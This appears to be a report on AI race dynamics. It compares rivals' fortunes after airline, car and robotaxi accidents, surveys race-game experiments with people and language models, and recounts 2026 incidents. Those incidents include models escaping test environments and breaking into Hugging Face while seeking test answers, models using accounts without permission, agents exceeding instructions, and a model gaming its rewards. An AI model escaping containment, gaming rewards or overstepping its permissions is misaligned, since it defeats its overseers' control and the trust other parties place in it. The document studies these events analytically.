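A weakened rival can also be a tougher competitor. Dou, Johnson and Wu (2025), in *Evidence on the Importance of Market Competition in Distress Propagation*, studied companies that local natural disasters had pushed into financial trouble. These companies cut their profit margins by about 0.8 percentage points, partly through aggressive pricing, and unaffected competitors cut theirs by almost as much. An AI developer that lost customers after an accident might try to win them back with low prices or an early release, and its rivals would feel pressure to respond.

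Air crashes are a closer comparison to an AI accident than bankruptcies, which usually reveal bad management or weak demand rather than danger. In a 1987 study of 49 crashes, cited in a thesis by Havelaar, Chance and Ferris found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.2 percent on the day and did not move significantly afterward. The worst fall was 11.4 percent, but the loss to most of these airlines was small.

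Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, measured how far each rival airline's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. If passengers switch airlines after a crash, rivals with a large overlap should do better than the rest. If people fly less, all airlines should lose something. They found evidence of both effects, so a crash can help an airline that flies the same routes and hurt one that doesn't.

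*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimated that a fatal crash cost the aircraft's manufacturer $21.3 million on average if it raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Regulation and lawsuits did not explain the whole loss, so customers were probably punishing the manufacturer as well.

Alarm can also spread far beyond the industry and fade within days. *Sentiment and stock prices* estimates that the stock market as a whole lost more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, though the actual damage was at most $1 billion. Prices recovered within two days. If AI developers' shares fell together after an incident, that alone would not show that the developers expected a lasting loss.

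### Recalls and the Volkswagen scandal

A car buyer who hears about a recall has to guess whether other cars have the same fault. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis tracked what people wrote online about 48 models from four brands through a series of recalls. According to the University of Washington (2015), a Toyota recall led to complaints about Honda and Nissan cars that had nothing wrong with them. Online chatter about a rival's recall reduced an innocent company's market value by an average of $7.3 million over six days, which is very little for a large car maker.

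Chrysler, however, gained sales and market value from Toyota's recalls, at least for a time. Buyers seem to have treated Japanese cars as one group and American cars as another. A recall at a leading brand also hurt a smaller brand more than a smaller brand's recall hurt the leading one. Apology advertisements hurt both the company that ran them and its rivals, apparently because they drew more attention to the problem. Borah advised companies to give customers the facts quickly instead.

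National reputation mattered even more in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted to installing software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, measured the effect on the other German car makers. Buyers valued those companies' vehicles at an average of $2,057 less, and the companies' annual sales fell by 34.6 percent. The damage was far greater than after an ordinary recall, perhaps because deliberate cheating makes people wonder what else similar companies have been hiding, while a faulty part affects only certain models.

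The air crash and car studies suggest that being similar to the firm that had the accident can help a rival or hurt it, depending on whom people blame. Customers who blame only that firm can easily switch to an airline with the same routes, or to a car of the same size and price. But if they think the cause is common to all such products, they will avoid the closest substitute first.

Customers can easily misjudge whether a rival's product has the same fault. After Toyota recalled cars with faulty accelerator pedals in 2010, General Motors tried to profit by offering buyers incentives and promising them peace of mind, though experts doubted that the offers would raise sales. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) note that some of the General Motors brands advertised most heavily at the time used the same faulty pedal.

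### Robotaxis after the Cruise crash

Of these industries, driverless taxis most resemble frontier AI. A few heavily funded companies develop similar software that learns from data, and nobody fully understands how it will behave. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours. A week later, regulators ordered Cruise to halve its fleet of 300 cars while they investigated several incidents (CalMatters, 2023).

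On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023), Cruise showed regulators, police and journalists clips that proved the other driver had hit her first, but did not show the regulators the part where its car dragged her.

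California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, citing safety and the company's failure to disclose the full details of the accident, according to the broadcaster KQED. Cruise then halted its robotaxis across the United States. General Motors had already lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in 2023, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. It stopped funding the robotaxi program in December 2024 (Sacra, *Cruise Exit Eases Waymo West Coast Expansion*).

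Waymo went on to dominate the market. When Cruise's chief executive resigned, InsideEVs wrote that Waymo was "perfectly positioned" to corner it, at least in America. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses official data to report that Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, a state record for the company.

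The crash may explain only part of what looks like a strong competitive effect. Waymo might have grown just as fast if Cruise had kept operating. General Motors might have given up on Cruise anyway, since robotaxis were extremely expensive to develop and Ford had already closed its own robotaxi company, Argo, in 2022. A safer conclusion is that one company's serious accident did not stop the technology or the company's main rival.

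The accident also did rivals some harm. Automotive World reported that the whole driverless market came under more scrutiny, and federal regulators investigated several collisions involving Waymo cars. Such scrutiny has a different effect from a general loss of customers. In the exposure model, it raises f for every developer, which hurts a careless company much more than a careful one.

Cruise's failure to show regulators the whole video probably helped Waymo. If Cruise had shown all of it, the main question might have been whether any driverless car could recognize that a person was trapped underneath. Instead, regulators could blame one company's conduct, and suspending that company was an obvious response.

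### When accidents led to common rules

In some industries, an accident harmed every company so much that they organized themselves. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, describes the aftermath of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but around 140,000 people left the area. Power companies canceled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012, so even companies that had never had an accident lost years of business.

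By December 1979, the industry had set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO wrote operating standards, inspected plants, and showed its members how each was performing. A company with a poor record had to explain itself to other companies whose future depended on its performance. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators copied the system internationally.

INPO addressed the trust problem that contagion creates. Its members wanted each other to be careful, and inspections let them see who was. They also had little to gain from a rival's misfortune, because most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies and customers who lost faith in one could not simply move to another. That made it much easier to share embarrassing information.

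Peer pressure can also work in a competitive race, at least in theory. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can slow down a careless one, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge with it, although doing so slows them down too. When a sanction stopped the careless developer completely, caution spread wherever it was better for everybody, even if the developer imposing the sanction also stopped. But sanctions also reduced innovation where racing would have been better for everybody.

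The chemical industry tried a similar program with less enforcement. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental principles that all its members had to adopt. For years, however, the program had no independent inspections or real penalties.

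In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution records of members and nonmembers. They found that members were improving more slowly, and that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. Some seem to have joined for the protection of the name without doing the work. This fits the contagion columns of the table. When bad publicity hurts all the companies, they have good reason to announce a common rule, but if nobody checks, each still saves money by ignoring it.

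A rule that binds every company can also help one of them compete. The chemical industry lobbied for ten years against limits on the gases that destroy the ozone layer. The Option Space describes how DuPont, one of the largest producers, changed sides once it had developed profitable substitutes. By the time the ozone hole made the danger urgent, a treaty no longer threatened DuPont's profits. AI developers might divide in the same way. The one that found safety work cheapest might support strict requirements that would cost its rivals more.

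Sometimes alarm passes without any lasting change. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, critics accused the World Health Organization of declaring an emergency far too late, and experts called for better international preparation, but governments agreed to no new binding rules. They began work on a pandemic treaty only in December 2021, well into the COVID-19 pandemic, and took more than three years to finish it. The treaty cannot be enforced directly, and the United States is not part of it. Unlike an industrial accident, an epidemic doesn't send customers to rival firms, so competition can't explain the failure in 2014. Preparation was expensive and easy to put off once the outbreak ended.

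### What AI developers share with these industries

The AI industry has some of the features that favor the competitive effect. It has few leading developers, their best public models are close in capability, and business customers can often switch models with little trouble. Anthropic's rapid rise past OpenAI suggests that many have switched. If customers blame one developer for an accident, its rivals are well placed to win its customers, as Waymo was.

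AI developers' finances, however, are a reason to expect one firm's accident to hurt its rivals. Lang and Stulz found that rivals in concentrated industries gained only if the industry had little debt. Anthropic's enormous computing commitments are not ordinary debt, but they are a similar burden. Developers with such large bills need investors and lenders to stay confident in AI as a whole. An incident that frightened those investors could hurt every developer, even if customers only moved from one to another.

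An accident at one firm is also more likely to hurt its rivals when they use the same technology. Anthropic's models have broken out of test environments, as OpenAI's have, so a customer who leaves OpenAI over such escapes has little reason to think that Anthropic has avoided the problem. Customers may switch anyway, as General Motors hoped they would after Toyota's recall.

People could blame the July incident on either OpenAI or the technology. Rivals could describe OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs as poor management at one company, but the models' skill at hacking makes people worry about advanced AI in general. Rivals that want to win customers have a reason to blame OpenAI, but if they want a common rule, they have to admit that the same thing could happen to them.

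The effect on rivals may depend on their nationality. An accident at one American developer could make people suspicious of the others and send some customers to Chinese models, much as Toyota's recalls helped Chrysler. American developers would then share the loss, so each would have a reason to want the others to be careful. They would also have more reason to fear that a slowdown limited to American companies would help Chinese ones.

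The exposure model depends most on how likely people are to find out about carelessness. In 2026, developers largely decided for themselves which incidents to disclose, so the probability may well have been below the 43 percent at which restraint becomes the better choice against a racing rival. When exposure is that unlikely, a developer that publishes its failures risks losing customers to others that have hidden theirs. Inspecting all developers would remove this disadvantage, as it did for nuclear operators. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and rivals' sales teams could use a report on one company's near misses. An AI version of INPO would need stronger confidentiality rules than the original, or a government that required everyone to take part.

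A few leaders could also influence the rest of the industry. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that imitate more successful competitors. Racing was much less common when a few developers had many competitors and the rest had few than when all had the same number. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that changing the behavior of those few could change the whole population. But if a leading developer gained customers after a rival's accident without having been any more careful, the developers imitating it would learn that caution was unnecessary.

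## How people and language models play race games

Models of the race assume that players work out their payoffs and act on them. Several research teams have tested whether people, or AI systems standing in for them, become more careful when a race becomes more dangerous. None of their experiments combines a race with a shared danger, and the one most like the AI race leaves out the danger.

### A race with a private risk

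In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe one and a half. The payoffs in each round were those of the exposure model without any exposure. Each company earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it.

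A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The three versions of the game differed only in this maximum. Players could see their own risk on the screen.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 at the 10 percent level, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent, so at the two higher levels both would be better off with mutual restraint. But a company that chooses Unsafe just once against a rival that never does will win the whole prize unless it loses everything. Even at the 90 percent level, the chance of that is only 10 percent, so the company can expect about 99. The greater danger makes mutual racing worse, but each company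 is still tempted to race a little, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the 10 percent level and 56 percent of the time at both higher levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level. Once they controlled for such differences, the gap between the 10 percent level and the higher levels was no longer statistically significant.

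The rival's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both companies had just chosen Safe, but the estimate goes in the opposite direction if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as causal.

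In this game, a company's recklessness endangers only itself, whereas the harm that people fear most from the AI race would be shared. A private loss should be a stronger deterrent than a shared one, so it is a bad sign that people responded so little to the risk of one in the game. However, the players were risking only their own winnings, and someone willing to do that might still hesitate to risk other people's lives.

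### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe in ten races at each risk level. The last row comes from an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players gradually copy the simple strategies that earn the most.

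| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

All three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5, which Pham and colleagues tested separately, came closest to the evolutionary model's sudden switch, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe at nearly the same average rate as people, but its choices, unlike theirs, depended little on its rival's last move.

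These choices may be weak evidence of how the models weigh danger. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small Qwen model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The models in the table may understand the game better, but that needs testing. Wording also affected choices more than risk did. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious person, Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, were almost unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe.

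Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, up from an average of about 55 percent against a single rival. Adding companies also makes safety more expensive relative to each company's share of the market, so GPT-5.4 nano may have been reacting to that rather than to the number of rivals. The companies share a market worth 4 per round, and choosing Safe costs each one 1, so two companies that both choose Safe earn 1 each, while five that all choose Safe lose 0.2 each.

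### A shared catastrophe with a hidden threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed a game in which the players share a danger. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes a version that 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and each pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

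When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups contributed only 77 chips on average, and nine of the ten had no chance of avoiding the loss. The ten groups had pledged about 158 chips on average, which was about twice what they gave and slightly more than the groups that knew the threshold had pledged.

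The collapse follows from the payoffs. If the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth player can save everybody from losing €15 by giving 15 chips. Those chips cost €6, so giving them is clearly worthwhile. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives the chip, who also receives the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The uncertainty has therefore turned a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all the players would gain if they all contributed but each does better by holding back.

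By this reasoning, groups should cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the range was 145 to 155 chips, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. When it was 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. The share of players who gave at least what they had pledged also fell as the range widened, from 98 percent with a known threshold to 80 percent with the narrowest range and 18 percent with the widest.

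An AI incident usually proves that a danger exists without showing where it begins. The Hugging Face break-in showed that models can escape from their tests and attack other companies, but not how capable a model must be before people permanently lose control of it. If that threshold could be almost anywhere, a developer that delays its next model by a month bears all the losses from the delay but lowers the risk only slightly. Learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected may not help much either, since the students cooperated just as well without knowing the exact loss. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain a joint slowdown, but they know exactly where their safety threshold lies, and these experiments suggest that the slowdown depends heavily on that knowledge.

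Proof that a threshold exists can still increase cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) cites another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. In the 2012 experiment, people facing an uncertain threshold most often contributed ten chips, all of them cheap. By analogy, developers might respond to an incident with inexpensive measures, such as isolating their tests better, but still refuse to delay a model.

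The analogy with AI is imperfect. Students who kept their chips saved money but did not win a market from those who contributed, so they had less temptation to hold back than developers have in a race. Students also partly made up for each other's shortfalls, whereas in the RAND model a single racer exposes everyone to the full danger. But both groups that missed a known threshold did so because one member in each gave far less than promised.

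### A warning in the middle of the game

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. An incident would happen during a race, and Hurlstone and colleagues tested a situation closer to that. They had 240 people at an Australian university play in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 per round. If a group's total was below the threshold at the end, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

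Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

| | Average group total | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | $119 | 90% |
| No warning | $101 | 42% |
| Vague warning ($84–$156) | $109 | 38% |
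| Precise warning ($108–$132) | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning made no clear difference, but the precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game, so people can change course after a bad start. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups of each kind, that could be luck.

Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe. That total required $22 from each member, and the average contribution was just under $21. Most groups had aimed for the middle of the range, where they still had an even chance of losing nearly everything. An AI warning precise enough to change developers' plans might therefore still leave them moving too fast. Many people would interpret a serious incident as a warning that the threshold is closer than everyone had thought, but Hurlstone and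 colleagues did not test that kind of warning.

### Cooperation in other games

Barrett and Dannenberg's groups behaved very differently depending on whether they faced a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, but language models, on average, do not. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about serious risks, each with the structure of a well-known game, and had 15 models choose for both sides. The models picked the action that was best for the two sides together 47 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemmas and only 57 percent of the time in the Stag Hunts, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

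The averages cover large differences between models. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. Some models cooperated less when cooperation made more sense for them individually. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas but 31 percent of the Stag Hunts, perhaps because holding back while a rival races is risky in both games.

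Models cooperated much more often, 77 percent of the time, in a game called Chicken. Each player still prefers to race if the other holds back, but if both race, each does even worse than by holding back while the other races. The AI race could have the same order of payoffs if a second racer adds enough danger of its own. The scenarios also differed in their stories, though, so the danger of mutual racing may not explain the whole increase.

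Cobben and colleagues tried five remedies. The one with the largest effect was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side. It raised the share of cooperative choices across all the games from 62 to about 93 percent. The researchers only had to add a few sentences telling the models that such a mediator existed, but real developers would first have to find one they trusted.

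### Students and language models in place of executives

The prize in the online race was £2, and the students in Magdeburg stood to lose €15. Larger sums might make people more careful or more competitive, and we can't tell which from either experiment. AI executives also answer to investors and have months to talk to each other. Those who rise to the top of a competitive industry may also be more likely to dislike losing.

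The results may not be peculiar to students. Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012, as Fernández Domingos and Han did later, that people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's behavior and the rules of the game mattered more, and those apply to executives too. The differences between versions of a game are therefore probably a better guide to developers' behavior than the rates themselves. It is plausible that developers match each other's carelessness and find it hard to make sacrifices when they don't know where the danger begins, but it doesn't follow that a developer will cut corners 56 percent of the time.

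Tabletop exercises allow richer decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game from 2018, participants play through possible futures of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, so it reports their impressions and does not count what players chose under different levels of danger. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may affect how people play it.

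Language models are the weakest substitute for executives. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91 percent of the time. A model's apparent caution can therefore depend on how the situation is described. But models' choices could matter directly if leaders ask them for advice. In one scenario, a defense minister and a rival must each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended going faster.

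## What OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals did after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI executives faced a real version of the choice that researchers had given to students and language models. According to the theory, rivals might keep racing or pause too, customers might move to a competitor, and the executives might ask for a common rule.

Between July and December, most rivals kept racing, one paused some of its work, the leaders of four companies called for a slowdown, and few customers switched providers.

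### The incidents

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models that escaped that month and broke into Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking skills and were apparently looking for the test's answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers. Another was a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release, and which it has since deactivated and made inaccessible to its researchers. The models also used accounts on four other services without permission.

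Anthropic checked its own tests in response to the news. According to the company, its staff began reading old transcripts on July 23, found cases where a Claude model might have reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. A week later Anthropic disclosed the three incidents it had found. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not needed to break out.

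On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports 19 such actions in the institute's testing, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta had also reported escapes from test environments.

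OpenAI's main rival had a comparable embarrassment within two weeks. The summer is therefore a poor test of how one developer's accident affects competitors that have had none, because few such competitors remained by August.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies continued some of their training. Most of the halts were in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error which behavior earns a reward.

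| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which a leading model could execute code or use tools connected to the internet | From July, with restarts case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | From July 23; running again by August 31 |
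| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning for unreleased models in higher-risk environments | Several weeks; mostly running again by August 31 |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | From September 25, with no end date announced |

On August 18, OpenAI gave details of its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week halt was over by then, but the largest run was still on hold while researchers did smaller ones to check the model's behavior and test the new safeguards. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that other research and product work had continued.

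OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, adds that the large run had restarted on August 28, about five and a half weeks after the July disclosure, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The large run was meant for future versions of Astra, the company's next major model. Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the model down.

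Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its October rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The delay to research presumably cost far more. The new monitoring is also a lasting expense, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing to build a better model.

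Anthropic described its own measures on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning only in the environments it considered riskier, and then installed software there that blocks a model's attempts to escape. Some of these environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or improve the software.

Anthropic had made some of its larger sacrifices months before the Hugging Face break-in. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because new ones were arriving faster than its systems could check them, and found problems in more than 10 percent. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features.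 Anthropic did all this because it was worried about its own training and about what attackers might do to a company with a model as capable as Mythos, not because of an accident at a rival.

On September 25 OpenAI made another disclosure, saying it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it began its second pause, stopping the training of its latest models, and this time rivals learned of the pause at once. *OpenAI pauses training of latest AI models* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had more safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

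### Why they paused

The break-in was only one of several reasons to slow down. Another was OpenAI's Astra model. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking skills, a level none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI's safety policy then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

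However, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Altman had already said in a late-July interview that OpenAI had paused training after the break-in. So Astra can't explain why the first pause began, though it probably explains why the largest run and much other work waited longer. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards, but OpenAI dates the two-week pause to the aftermath of the break-in.

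The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, five days after Anthropic had stopped its evaluations and a week after OpenAI had announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". Some people in the industry still credited it with the pauses. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI asks whether the pauses are a success story for the statement. It may have made it easier to keep a pause going and to talk about it in public.

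Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions less flattering explanations. The developers may have wanted to keep other companies out of the market, or to rein in wild spending before they sold shares to the public, or they may have run out of computing power. A shortage of computing power fits badly with OpenAI's decision to devote more computing to monitoring. It is harder to tell whether the planned share sales were a motive, because a pause saves money and lowers the risk of another scandal just before the sale, but also gives investors a reason to doubt that growth will continue.

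OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The head of safety systems and several other senior people concerned with safety or ethics had recently left. Losing researchers because it races is a serious private loss for a company whose main assets are its researchers and its computers.

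Developers could also see regulation coming. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and a developer that may have to wait for the government anyway gives up less by waiting voluntarily. Anthropic had particular reason to take this seriously because, as Quartz reported, a government order in June had forced it to take its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after their launch.

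Public alarm grew after September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". This was too late to explain the summer's pauses, but the alarm may have made OpenAI quicker to stop on September 25.

The pauses hardly count as restraint in the game's sense, because each company chose its pause alone and no rival had promised anything in return. Both companies mainly stopped the work most likely to lead to another escape, and they resumed most of it once they had new protections. A developer that fears a repeat of its own accident behaves this way, and that fear can be reason enough to pause even if rivals keep racing. If the pauses had come from a new belief in a shared catastrophe, their length should have depended much more on what rivals were doing.

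Astral Codex Ten argues that if one developer stopped for good, AI development as a whole would slow by less than 10 percent and might even speed up, because the developer's researchers would take jobs at competitors and its cloud providers would find other customers. The events of 2026 don't test this argument, since few people change jobs over a two-week pause. Freedman argues that the pause made employees more likely to stay.

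### What the other developers did

For two weeks in August, the two leading developers seemed to disagree. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. On August 31, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier position. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because it had paused certain environments rather than whole models. But its pause must have been under way, or have only just ended, when it made the August 14 statement.

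Even in a Stag Hunt, a pause that rivals don't know about can't encourage them to pause too. Anthropic kept quiet for a month, so OpenAI could not have been following its example. Anthropic stopped its evaluations because of what it found in its own records. The two pauses look like separate reactions to similar accidents.

OpenAI's disclosure did lead Anthropic to find a similar weakness of its own within two days. None of the models of the race includes this effect, which depends on the first company admitting what happened and is more likely to lead to repairs than to a slower race.

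When Anthropic revealed its pause, Nolan described it as only the second of the leading developers to do so. Google, Meta and xAI had announced nothing similar, although Meta's models had also escaped from tests.

On September 30, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a restricted group and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published two weeks later, sets out the company's approach to the model's safety and security. A restricted release protects the public from misuse and costs the developer some sales. It doesn't slow the race much, because the developer can still use the model in-house to build the next one.

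Google also reorganized its safety staff. The Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) said that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, would move in September from Google DeepMind to the division that handles public policy. The move might make them more independent of the people who build the models, or give them less influence over those people.

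In late October, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $40 billion to buy more AI chips for its growing cloud business.

Chinese developers were also trying to catch up, partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a rival's. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cites a report that they were doing this with Google's newest models. Google was banning suspicious accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently acted against similar attempts.

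The Trump administration's main argument against a pause is that China would not join it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, helps a follower catch up with a leader that has stopped, as long as the leader's best model is on sale. But a follower that relies on copying needs new models to copy, so a leader that delays its next release delays the follower too, and copying alone would not let Chinese developers pull ahead.

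### Whether customers moved

Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and bills, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer in a given month. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* covers June, before the incidents. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* covers July, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* covers August, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers October. The figures for all developers in September, for OpenAI in July and for xAI in June are calculated from the monthly changes.

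| Share of businesses paying | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
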